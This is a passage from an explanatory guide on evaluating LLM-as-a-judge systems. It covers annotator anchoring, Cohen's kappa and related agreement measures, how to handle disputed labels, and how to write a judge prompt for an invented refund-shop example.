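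Having people correct a judge's verdicts can bias the labels, even if it looks quicker than labelling from scratch. Laura Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that people who see the machine's answer first tend to stay close to it (anchoring), and that overworked reviewers simply approve what they are shown. If the corrected verdicts are then added to the judge's prompt as examples, the judge learns from labels it has already influenced.

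Dietz cites *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 150 people read witness testimony from three cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The researchers also showed them an assessment of each case, supposedly from an AI system, and deliberately made one of the three wrong. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

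Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment outright, so Dietz overstates the result by calling it blind agreement. When asked to confirm or modify the assessment, nearly half of the people who saw it before judging for themselves changed it to "medium", which was also wrong. Even among people who had already given their own judgement, accuracy dropped from 66% to 43% once they saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. An evaluator should therefore save the original labels and not let annotators revise them in light of the judge's verdicts.

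Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how anchoring affects an evaluation. In their preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quotation, and some groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions did not save time. On one set of conversations, 40% of GPT-4's tags were also chosen by at least three of the five people when they saw no suggestions. With suggestions, the share was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions as text, although its tags were identical in both cases.

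Measuring agreement among the annotators would not reveal this problem, because annotators who lean towards the same suggestions also agree more with each other. The crowdworkers were labelling subjective themes, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions better.

Reading the judge's reasoning can still help people develop a criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain describes building a judge for Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-English questions into database queries. The company's expert, Phillip Carter, received a spreadsheet of the judge's critiques and verdicts and added his own. Carter realised from the critiques that he had been inconsistent on certain edge cases. This is a good use of development data, but anchoring may have contributed to the agreement of over 90% that Husain reports after three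 rounds. The refund shop therefore needs labels for the 200 test replies from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

Dietz also has reservations about unaided labelling, because it is slow and people are bad at reducing a long answer and a complex set of criteria to a single number. This objection is weaker when the annotator only answers one yes/no question about a short reply. Dietz prefers to have experts list the information an answer should contain and let a language model look for it. This method suits research questions better than the refund criterion, which concerns what a reply must not promise.

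### Cohen's kappa

The two annotators' labels for the refund shop's 200 test replies, which are invented like the rest of the example, form this table:

| | Second annotator: pass | Second annotator: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: pass** | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| **First annotator: fail** | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 176 of the 200 replies, or 88%. But two people who pass most replies will often agree even if their labels are unrelated to the content of the replies. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

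The first annotator passes 82% of the replies and the second passes 80%. If their labels were unrelated, both would pass 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656 of the replies and both would fail 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036. They would therefore agree on 0.656 + 0.036 = 0.692 of them by chance. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for chance agreement:

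κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.188 / 0.308 = 0.61

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

James recommends reporting a confidence interval with any measure of agreement. For these 200 replies, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.47 to 0.75. With 50 replies in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.33 to 0.89. In the early rounds, the shop therefore learns more from reading the disagreements than from calculating kappa.

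Kappa also doesn't show whether one annotator is stricter than the other. Here the 24 disagreements are split 14 to 10, so the two are about equally strict. If the first annotator had passed all 24 disputed replies and the second had failed them all, kappa would be almost the same, at 0.62, but the remedy would be quite different. A one-sided split like that suggests that the annotators have different standards for a pass, which one extra sentence in the guidelines might fix, while a mixed split suggests carelessness or several separate confusions.

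### Kappa when failures are rare

Suppose one annotator fails five of 100 outputs and the other passes them all, an example Arize also uses. They agree on 95% of the outputs, but chance agreement is also 0.95 (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0), so kappa is 0. This seems right, because an annotator who passes everything provides no information about which outputs are bad.

In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. On five other items, every answer was the same. Kappa is undefined in that case because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

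Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some treat it as a defect. To see what is going on, imagine two annotators whose skill never changes. Each correctly fails 90% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. Only the share of bad outputs varies:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Raw agreement | Kappa | When one annotator fails an output, how often the other does too |
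|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.67 | 75% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 46% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 | 18% |

Kappa drops from 0.72 to 0.13 even though the annotators are equally careful throughout. A lower kappa therefore doesn't show that one team's guidelines are worse than another's if the outputs they label have different failure rates. The low value does reflect a real problem, though. When only 1% of outputs are bad, most of an annotator's "fail" labels are false alarms, as most of a judge's flags would be, and this can't be seen from the raw agreement of 90%.

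An evaluator can get more failures to study by adding suspicious outputs to the sample. Kappa then describes that sample rather than live traffic, so the report should state how the evaluator chose the outputs.

### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Cohen's kappa requires two annotators who both label every output. If three or more people label each output, Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some have skipped outputs, so it suits a large project that divides the outputs among a changing group of people. It can also handle ordered labels, treating ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

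Alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, using the formula α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the expected disagreement. The refund annotators disagree on 24 of 200 replies, so Dₒ is 0.12. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 400 (324 passes and 76 fails) differ, which is 2 × 324 × 76 / (400 × 399) = 0.309. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.309 = 0.61, almost identical to kappa.

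Gwet's AC1 is meant for samples where one label dominates. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. For the refund replies, π is 0.81, which gives chance agreement of 0.308 and an AC1 of (0.88 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308) = 0.83.

The following table compares the measures on the refund replies and on two samples of 100 outputs in which failures are rare. In the first sample, one annotator fails five outputs and the other fails none. In the second, each annotator fails five outputs, including three that both fail.

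| | Refund replies | Five failures against none | Five failures each, three shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on failures | 0.68 | 0 | 0.60 |

AC1 gives nearly the same score to two annotators who find mostly the same failures as to a pair in which one finds none. Its supporters are right that it is stable, but here it is stable because it gives so much credit for agreeing on the easy passes. James notes that researchers with very unbalanced labels have reported AC1 alongside kappa, which is reasonable, but reporting AC1 alone would be misleading if the evaluation is meant to find failures. Alpha does not solve the problem either, since with two annotators and no missing labels it behaves almost exactly like kappa.

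The last row is easier to interpret than any of the chance-corrected measures. It is twice the number of outputs that both annotators failed, divided by the total number of "fail" labels. For the refund replies this is 2 × 26 / (36 + 40) = 0.68. Readers can calculate any other measure they prefer if a report gives this figure and the full two-by-two table.

### What counts as enough agreement

Papers often describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial" agreement, a term from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, a kappa up to 0.2 is slight agreement, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that Landis and Koch themselves called these divisions arbitrary.

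Later scales use different words for the same numbers. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how people classify recordings of blood flow, also applied a stricter scale by McHugh, which labels 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate". According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh objected that calling 61% agreement "substantial" is misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. The caution is sensible, but the argument is mistaken because a kappa of 0.61 does not mean that 61% of labels are correct. The refund annotators, for example, have a kappa of 0.61 and disagree on 12% of replies.

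The bands also don't adjust for the failure rate. The imaginary annotators in the previous table go from "substantial" to "slight" agreement when only the failure rate changes and their skill stays the same.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, explains that whether agreement is good enough depends on what the labels are for. The same kappa may be acceptable for one purpose and too low for another. The refund shop's two annotators give similar overall pass rates, 82% and 80%, so their labels may be good enough for tracking that rate. Their labels are less satisfactory for deciding which replies to escalate to a manager, because the second annotator passed 10 of the 36 replies that the first one failed.

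High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, either. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Common Law Annotations* that high agreement is not enough to ensure validity or even reproducibility. If both refund annotators believe that the 30 days run from the order date instead of the delivery date, they can agree on every reply and still fail some good ones. Someone has to check the labels against the policy to find the mistake.

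### One expert or several annotators

These measures all require at least two annotators, but Hamel Husain advises most small and medium-sized companies to rely on one. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), he recommends appointing a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a customer service director for a support assistant. This expert may consult colleagues but makes the final decision on every label, which avoids conflicting labels and long committee discussions. Husain recommends using several annotators, and measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, mainly for large organisations and for products that span different fields or cultures.

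Much of this is good advice. A product needs one standard, and someone needs the authority to decide whether an implied promise counts as a promise, because averaging five vague opinions would not settle the question.

The drawback is that one person's labels don't show how often other people would disagree with them. If the expert fails 20% of replies, the shop can't tell whether any competent reader would do the same or half of those failures are a matter of taste. Husain suggests that a product's scope may be too broad if the team feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction. That is sometimes true, but physicians applying HealthBench's specific criteria to individual answers disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and narrowing a product's scope would not necessarily remove that kind of disagreement.

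A lone expert can at least check their own labels for inconsistency, which Carter's experience at Honeycomb shows is a real risk. The expert relabels a shuffled sample a few weeks later without looking at the old labels, and the evaluator calculates kappa between the two sets. A low kappa means that even the criterion's author applies it inconsistently, but a high one doesn't show that anyone else would agree with the labels.

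Adding more annotators to each output helps most when the evaluator wants to know how opinion is divided. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that a single majority label hides the difference between a narrow split and near-unanimity. The Decoder reports that the same research found three to five raters per example are often too few for reliable results. It also found that evaluations based on majority votes need many examples with fewer raters each, while those that try to capture the full range of opinion need more raters on fewer examples.

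The refund shop wants one usable standard and some idea of how reliable it is, so it can combine the two approaches. Its customer service director is in charge of the guidelines and makes the final decisions, but the director and a colleague label the same 200 test replies independently. At a minute per reply, the colleague's labeling takes less than four hours.

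## What to do with outputs on which competent annotators disagree

The refund shop's two annotators disagreed on 24 of the 200 test replies, and each of these needs a reference label before the shop can test its judge. The right remedy depends on whether an annotator was careless, the guidelines have a gap or both labels are reasonable, so having the customer service director pick the label won't always be appropriate.

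### Finding the cause of a dispute

Annotators often disagree mainly for reasons other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements about which of two chatbot answers is better into ten categories. Most came from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the answers, not from random error. The proportions may differ for pass/fail labels, because applying a single criterion leaves less room for taste.

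Annotators' reasons help separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tests this on a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain each label, then check in a second round whether the explanation supports it. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it rejects it in the second round, while conflicting labels that pass the check count as legitimate variation.

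The shop can do the same on a small scale. Each annotator writes a sentence about each of the 24 replies and rereads it alone before the two of them talk. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Cause | Replies | Remedy | Settled as pass | Settled as fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, such as a misread delivery date | 7 | Relabel | 4 | 3 |
| Gap in the guidelines, such as no rule on implied promises | 11 | Write a ruling and apply it | 3 | 8 |
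| Both labels defensible | 6 | Record this, and choose a working label | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** | | **10** | **14** |

The shop tests its judge against 160 passes and 40 fails, which include the 150 replies that both annotators passed and the 26 that both failed.

### Writing a ruling

For the 11 replies that the existing criteria did not cover, the director writes a rule that a reply fails if it would lead a reasonable customer to expect a refund that the policy does not allow, even if it never mentions money. "Leave it with me, I'll get this sorted for you" now fails when the customer is 41 days past delivery. "I'll pass your message to the returns team" passes because it promises only that someone will read the message.

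The annotators then check the ruling against all 200 replies, because they may have agreed on a label for a reason that the ruling contradicts. In this example, no agreed label changes. The shop would have done better to find the gap using its development replies, since a rule worded to fit these 11 test replies may make the judge look slightly better than it is.

Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan, Yean and 13 language models separately applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. For one study with poor agreement, the three researchers added clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

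Some of that gain may come from memory, since the same people wrote the new rules and relabelled the same texts. The models had no such memory, and most of the recent ones also agreed more with the three researchers under the new rules. Several reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

The same experiment suggests an easy way to find gaps early. In the seven studies with better human agreement, the models' average disagreement was 0.250 on texts that divided the researchers and 0.075 on the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is an even split. The shop could run several models over its unlabelled replies and have people read the ones on which the models disagree.

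But a reply may be unclear to people even when the models all agree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on questions about everyday cultural knowledge. On answer quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria it was only 58% and 66% as high, although the judges agreed well with one another. The shop should therefore add some randomly chosen replies to the ones the models flag.

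### Letting annotators mark every defensible label

Annotators still disagree about six replies after the ruling. One is "I'll see what we can do about your refund", sent to a customer whose order arrived 41 days earlier. Some customers would take this as a polite way of ending the conversation, and others would start waiting for the money. Annotators can't settle which interpretation is reasonable by reading the reply more carefully.

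Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study outputs on which competent annotators disagree. They define rating indeterminacy as a criterion having several valid interpretations, so that more than one label is correct. Evaluators usually make each person select one label (forced choice), merge the labels into one, and give the judge a point for matching it. Guerdan and colleagues instead let people mark every label they consider defensible, which they call a response set. For a pass/fail criterion, the response set can be pass only, fail only, or both.

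When annotators must choose one label, their labels don't show whether they disagree or are undecided. Suppose three of ten annotators pass the reply above and seven fail it. Each may be sure of their label, or all ten may think either label would do and have picked one only because they had to. Response sets, in which annotators mark every label they would accept, distinguish the two situations. The share who accept "pass" is 0.3 in the first and 1.0 in the second, and the share who accept "fail" is 0.7 in the first and 1.0 in the second. Adding annotators doesn't help if they too must choose one label, because the split can stay at three to seven in either situation.

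How much forced choice hides depends on how often people choose one label while also accepting the other. For a label o₊ (say "pass") and its opposite o₋, the framework expresses this as

β = P(o₊ is in the response set | the forced choice was o₋)

β is the share of people choosing "fail" who would also have accepted "pass", so a β of 0.3 means three in ten of them. If β is 0, the forced labels lose no information, because everyone who chose "fail" thinks that only "fail" is right.

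Language models differ widely in β. Estimates for different judges ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on whether a summary was fluent. Two LLM judges, or an LLM judge and a person, can therefore assess an ambiguous output the same way and still return opposite verdicts when they have to choose one.

With response sets, the evaluator also has to decide how to treat ambiguous outputs by choosing a threshold, τ. An output counts as a failure if the share of people who accept "fail" is greater than τ. A shop that wants a manager to see every reply a customer might take as a promise sets τ low. A shop that automatically blocks replies that fail might set it high, to avoid blocking replies that most people would accept.

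### How forced labels can select the worse judge

Suppose the shop is choosing between two judges and tries both on 100 replies. People find 70 clearly acceptable, 10 clearly bad, and 20 for which either label is defensible. When forced to choose, they pass all 20.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the 20 ambiguous replies when forced to choose | Pass | Fail |
| Agreement with people's forced labels | 100% | 80% |
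| Response set for the 20 ambiguous replies | Pass only | Pass and fail |
| Replies found, out of the 30 for which "fail" is defensible | 10 | 30 |

Judge A gets a perfect score on the usual test and Judge B a mediocre one. But Judge A misses 20 of the 30 replies that could defensibly fail, which is a problem if the shop wants a manager to see all of them. Judge B's assessments match people's, except that it chooses the opposite label when a reply could defensibly pass or fail.

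This example is extreme, but Guerdan and colleagues found the same kind of error with 9 commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They took the judge that each measure of agreement ranked first and tested how well it filtered outputs, where it should suppress the same ones as people would, and how well it estimated how common a property is. Judges selected by agreement with forced labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an illustration in the project's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came fourth when the ranking used forced labels.

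The 31% is the worst result, and it depends on an assumption about how often the original annotators would have marked both labels, which nobody knows. The existing datasets contained only forced human labels, so the experiment reconstructed the human response sets using different values of β over the range estimated for the models. The models are also old by now, but the argument doesn't depend on them because it requires only that people and judges break ties differently.

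The first recommendation is to specify the task fully, either by telling annotators what to do when both labels seem defensible or by giving them a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, response sets, in which annotators mark every label they find defensible, are the better format. An evaluator who already has many forced labels can collect both formats for about 100 outputs, then estimate how many of the remaining forced labels were given when both labels seemed defensible. According to the repository, marking both labels may even be less work on a yes/no question, because annotators don't have to agonise over a choice.

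The refund shop should collect response sets for a random 100 of its test replies, not only the disputed ones, because two annotators who both passed a reply may each have thought it could just as well fail.

### Which label to record

A majority vote would require a third annotator. It works well for slips, because two people seldom misread the same date, but rereading the reply takes less work. If the disagreement comes from a gap in the guidelines, the result depends on which reading the third annotator favours, and annotators still have no rule for the next reply. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating merged labels as uniquely correct.

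An expert's ruling is better for settling gaps in the labeling criteria because it comes with a reason that people can apply to other replies. When both labels are defensible, the expert's choice is only a convention. This is harmless if the team remembers that, but it causes problems if someone later counts the judge's opposite verdict as a mistake and rewrites the prompt to fix it.

A third label, "unclear", keeps that information, but people use it to avoid hard decisions, as they do the middle of a rating scale. The shop can reduce this risk by allowing the label only after the two annotators have compared reasons and can write down both readings. If either annotator can't state the other's case, the disagreement probably comes from a slip or a gap.

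The last possibility is to keep the whole spread of labels and report a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds for this purpose: count all the ambiguous outputs as 0, then count them all as 1. If the shop treats all 24 disputed replies as ambiguous, its pass rate lies between 150/200 and 174/200, or 75% and 87%. Once it has sorted them, only six are ambiguous and 157 are settled passes, so the range shrinks to between 157/200 and 163/200, or 78.5% and 81.5%. (This range covers only ambiguity. The uncertainty from having sampled just 200 replies comes on top.)

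It seems best for the shop to have the director rule on the six ambiguous replies and to keep a record of them. Testing the judge requires one label per reply, which the director's working labels provide. With the record, the shop can check whether a conclusion would change if those six labels were reversed. A project with many contested outputs, such as one that grades political bias, has more reason to keep every annotator's label.

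### What happens if the evaluator drops disputed outputs

It is tempting to leave out the 24 disputed replies, on the grounds that a judge can't fairly be blamed for missing a target that people can't agree on. Suppose the judge's 176 correct verdicts on the test set divide like this:

| | All 200 replies | 176 undisputed | 24 disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge matches the reference label | 176 (88%) | 162 (92%) | 14 (58%) |
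| Sensitivity | 144/160 = 0.90 | 138/150 = 0.92 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Specificity | 32/40 = 0.80 | 24/26 = 0.92 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Share that humans pass | 80% | 85% | 42% |

Dropping the 24 disputed replies raises agreement from 88% to 92% and specificity from 0.80 to 0.92, although the judge's verdicts haven't changed. Six of the eight bad replies that it passed are among those dropped, so the report leaves out most of the judge's worst errors. The system's failure rate also appears to fall, from 20% to 15%, because annotators disagree more often about replies that are close to failing. The judge will still have to grade such replies on live traffic.

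Results from current models show a similar effect. He et al. tested judges on three sets of software texts that several people had rated. One task was to score how well a short summary covered what a piece of Java code does. Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with the human label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.59 over all 594 summaries and 0.68 over the 305 on which all three raters gave the same score. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.52 and 0.58. Both judges were still well short of 1 on the unanimous summaries, so human disagreement can't be the only reason they differ from the human labels.

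Dropping disputed items can also make a judge look worse. When Opus 4.8 judged how well messages explain the reason for a code change, its alpha was 0.60 over all messages and −0.03 over those on which the raters were unanimous. He et al. attribute such low values to skewed scores, which depress alpha in the same way that rare failures depress kappa. Dropping disputed items can also leave few messages to score. All six raters agreed on how well a message describes a change for only 8.5% of the messages, and keeping only those made the confidence intervals 1.3 to 2 times as wide.

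Looking only at disputed items can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the judge seem better than people. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median human score was between 0.41 and 0.45, while the human raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. But those summaries were selected because the raters disagreed on them. To test the effect of this selection, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That person also seemed to beat the raters, by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

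A fair report therefore gives the judge's results for all outputs first, then for the agreed and disputed ones separately. If it needs a single number that depends less on disputed outputs, it can give them less weight instead of removing them. He and colleagues propose such a score. On one criterion, the most disputed messages made up half of the items but received 17% of the weight.

### Judges that settle vague terms unnoticed

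On live traffic, the judge decides what to do with unclear outputs, instead of a person. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects that a model asked to apply a vague term picks one of the term's legitimate meanings and presents the result as if there had been nothing to decide. The paper gives the example of an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue in 2023. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show that.

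People and institutions also decide what vague terms mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ in three ways. A model applies its reading to a huge number of cases, people tend to treat its confident answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author whose reasons others can contest or appeal. Testing whether several judges agree doesn't answer this objection, because they may all have adopted the same reading, and their agreement would then make a contested choice look like a fact.

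For the refund shop, a written ruling addresses much of this. An annotator, a manager or a customer's lawyer can read the rule, disagree with it and get it changed. Without a written ruling, the judge still follows some rule about implied promises, but nobody chose it and it may change when the shop switches models. The shop also has the authority to decide what its own staff may promise. No company has the same authority to decide what counts as a "legitimate viewpoint", a term in a rubric that OpenAI wrote for a judge of political bias in ChatGPT. A written definition of that term is still better than none, but it won't end the dispute.

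A ruling also can't remove all vagueness. The director's rule refers to what a "reasonable customer" would expect, and the judge has to interpret that phrase in every close case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a term has separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a fuzzy edge. A definition can resolve ambiguity, but it often only shifts the fuzzy edge of a vague term.

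The remaining close cases can go back to people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. The refund shop could do this with its own rule, and the director could extend the ruling to cover each flagged reply or add it to the list of replies for which both labels are defensible. The method misses cases where every paraphrase leads the model to the same questionable reading, so the director should also read a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts.

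## Writing the judge's instructions

Once the refund shop has settled how people should label replies, it has to explain that standard to a model that has no information about the shop. The prompt below does this. Double braces mark where a program inserts the details of each case.

```text
You will grade one reply that a shop's assistant sent to a customer.

QUESTION
Does the reply promise something that the refund policy does not allow?

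REFUND POLICY
The shop refunds unused goods if the customer asks within 30 days of
delivery. Count from the day of delivery, not the day of the order.

A reply fails if it would lead a reasonable customer to expect a refund that the policy does not allow, even if it doesn't mention money.

PASS
Pass every other reply. In particular, pass a reply that
- promises a refund that the policy allows
- promises only that someone will read the customer's message
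- refuses a refund, even if the policy allows one
- is rude or unhelpful but promises nothing forbidden
Other checks cover rudeness, unhelpfulness and wrong refusals.

EXAMPLES
{{graded examples go here}}

FACTS OF THE CASE
Days from delivery to the customer's request: {{days}}
Condition of the goods, according to the customer: {{condition}}

CUSTOMER'S MESSAGE
{{message}}

REPLY TO GRADE
{{reply}}

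YOUR ANSWER
First write a critique of one to three sentences. Quote the words in the
reply that decide the question, and compare them with the policy and the
facts. Then give your verdict, "pass" or "fail". Use this form:
{"critique": "...", "verdict": "..."}
```

### What each part does

A good judge prompt asks one question and includes the information needed to answer it. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommend splitting most criteria that contain "and". They also recommend replacing "Mentions the capital city of Canada" with "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa", because the first version relies on the judge to know the answer.

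The pass and fail rules repeat the annotators' guidelines, including the director's ruling on implied promises. The "PASS" list covers replies that a judge might fail for the wrong reason. For example, a mistaken refusal passes because it is a fault but not a forbidden promise.

The words "pass" and "fail" also prevent a common confusion about which label is the good one. The judge template in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) asks whether a response meets a criterion, true or false. If the criterion describes a fault, "true" means the response has that fault, so the template needs a long explanation that a good response should get "false".

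Some templates offer a third answer. *Autorubric* (2026), a grading framework, lets the judge say it cannot assess the criterion, but only when it genuinely can't tell. Models may overuse such an option. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), where models and people labelled court opinions, most disagreements may have come from models choosing "unknown" instead of committing to an answer. A simpler option for the refund shop is to have a program send any reply with a missing delivery date to a person before the judge sees it.

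The judge should get the same facts the annotators saw. In the same legal study, people read a court's opinion and the dissent together, and every model agreed with them more when it also read both together. The program calculates the days since delivery, because code subtracts reliably.

Giving the judge more source material does not always help. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. The refund clause is therefore a better choice than the shop's whole staff handbook. The prompt should also leave out scores from earlier rounds of grading. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges with random low scores presented as a previous judge's verdict, and concluded that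 such scores compromise the judge's independence.

Asking the judge to quote the reply ties its critique to specific text. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

The fixed form at the end lets a program read the verdict. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires its judges to follow an exact schema for this reason. Strict formats may make a judge reason worse, as they sometimes did with older models. A reasonable compromise is to leave the critique as free text inside the form, as in the refund prompt.

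### How much detail to include

Studies disagree about whether detailed instructions help. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts that only named a quality, such as "logicality", with prompts that defined it and described every score. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human scores at 0.468 with the name alone and 0.469 with the full description. The models in that study are obsolete, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts for current models too, because longer prompts made their LLM judges grade exam answers more strictly but hardly more accurately.

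Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements an output had to meet reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other addition to the prompt.

These results are compatible if the value of detailed instructions depends on whether the model learned the standard in training. Training data covers logic extensively, so the instructions don't need to define it. But the model can't have learned from that data that this shop counts from the day of delivery, or that a wrong refusal belongs to another check. Such details are worth including, while a paragraph on the importance of careful grading probably isn't.

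### Honeycomb and critique shadowing

Hamel Husain extracts such local rules from an expert's verdicts and critiques, a method he calls "critique shadowing". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* includes the judge prompt he wrote with this method for Honeycomb's database query assistant.

The judge's prompt contained a description of Honeycomb's query language, some guidelines, and three example queries with grades and critiques by the company's expert, Phillip Carter. In one example, a user asked for the slowest trace (a trace records one request's path through a software system), and Carter marked the assistant's query as bad. The query looked up the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace, so it would have shown how the maximum changed over time but not which trace was slowest.

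Another user wanted a count per hour, and the assistant's query covered only one hour. Carter marked this as a fail too, because an hourly pattern only shows over a longer period, and in his critique he asked for at least ten hours. Few people would think of that rule before seeing a query that broke it. The judge could not have learned the rule from the label "bad" alone, which is why Husain wants critiques detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The mistakes he sees most often in judge prompts are missing or terse critiques, examples that lack the context the expert had, and examples that are too similar.

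Husain compared the judge's critiques and verdicts with Carter's in a spreadsheet, and revised the prompt by hand after each round. By the third round, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of the queries. About half of the queries were bad, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. 90% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8.

That is a good result for so little work, but it comes from one expert and one product. Husain also tuned the prompt on the same labels he compared it with, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge would do on new queries. His guide does recommend calculating error rates on unseen data. Carter also discovered inconsistencies in his own verdicts during the process, so some of the gain in agreement may have come from him changing his mind.

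The case doesn't show how much the critiques contributed, either. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) gave models a legal expert's comments in their original brief form and a polished version. Agreement was usually fair with both, but 30 documents were too few for reliable figures.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its answer one word at a time, so a critique can influence the verdict only if the critique comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before choosing between two answers with judges that gave only a verdict. Most models were less consistent without the explanation. On hard comparisons, the measured consistency of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, worsened by 52%, while a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly. Higher consistency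 doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that written reasoning added little once GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had detailed criteria. Current models usually reason internally before writing anything, and more of this reasoning seems to make little difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering the effort setting from medium to low had no effect on accuracy or leniency. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) raised the setting to high for three inexpensive models on nine sets of human-graded outputs. Overall accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, but the cost of running Gemini 3.8 Flash doubled.

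None of these results shows that a judge doesn't need reasoning, since both 2026 studies only compared different amounts of it. A short critique also adds little output and helps whoever debugs the prompt. If the judge writes that a customer is "within 30 days of ordering", the shop can see which instruction the judge misread.

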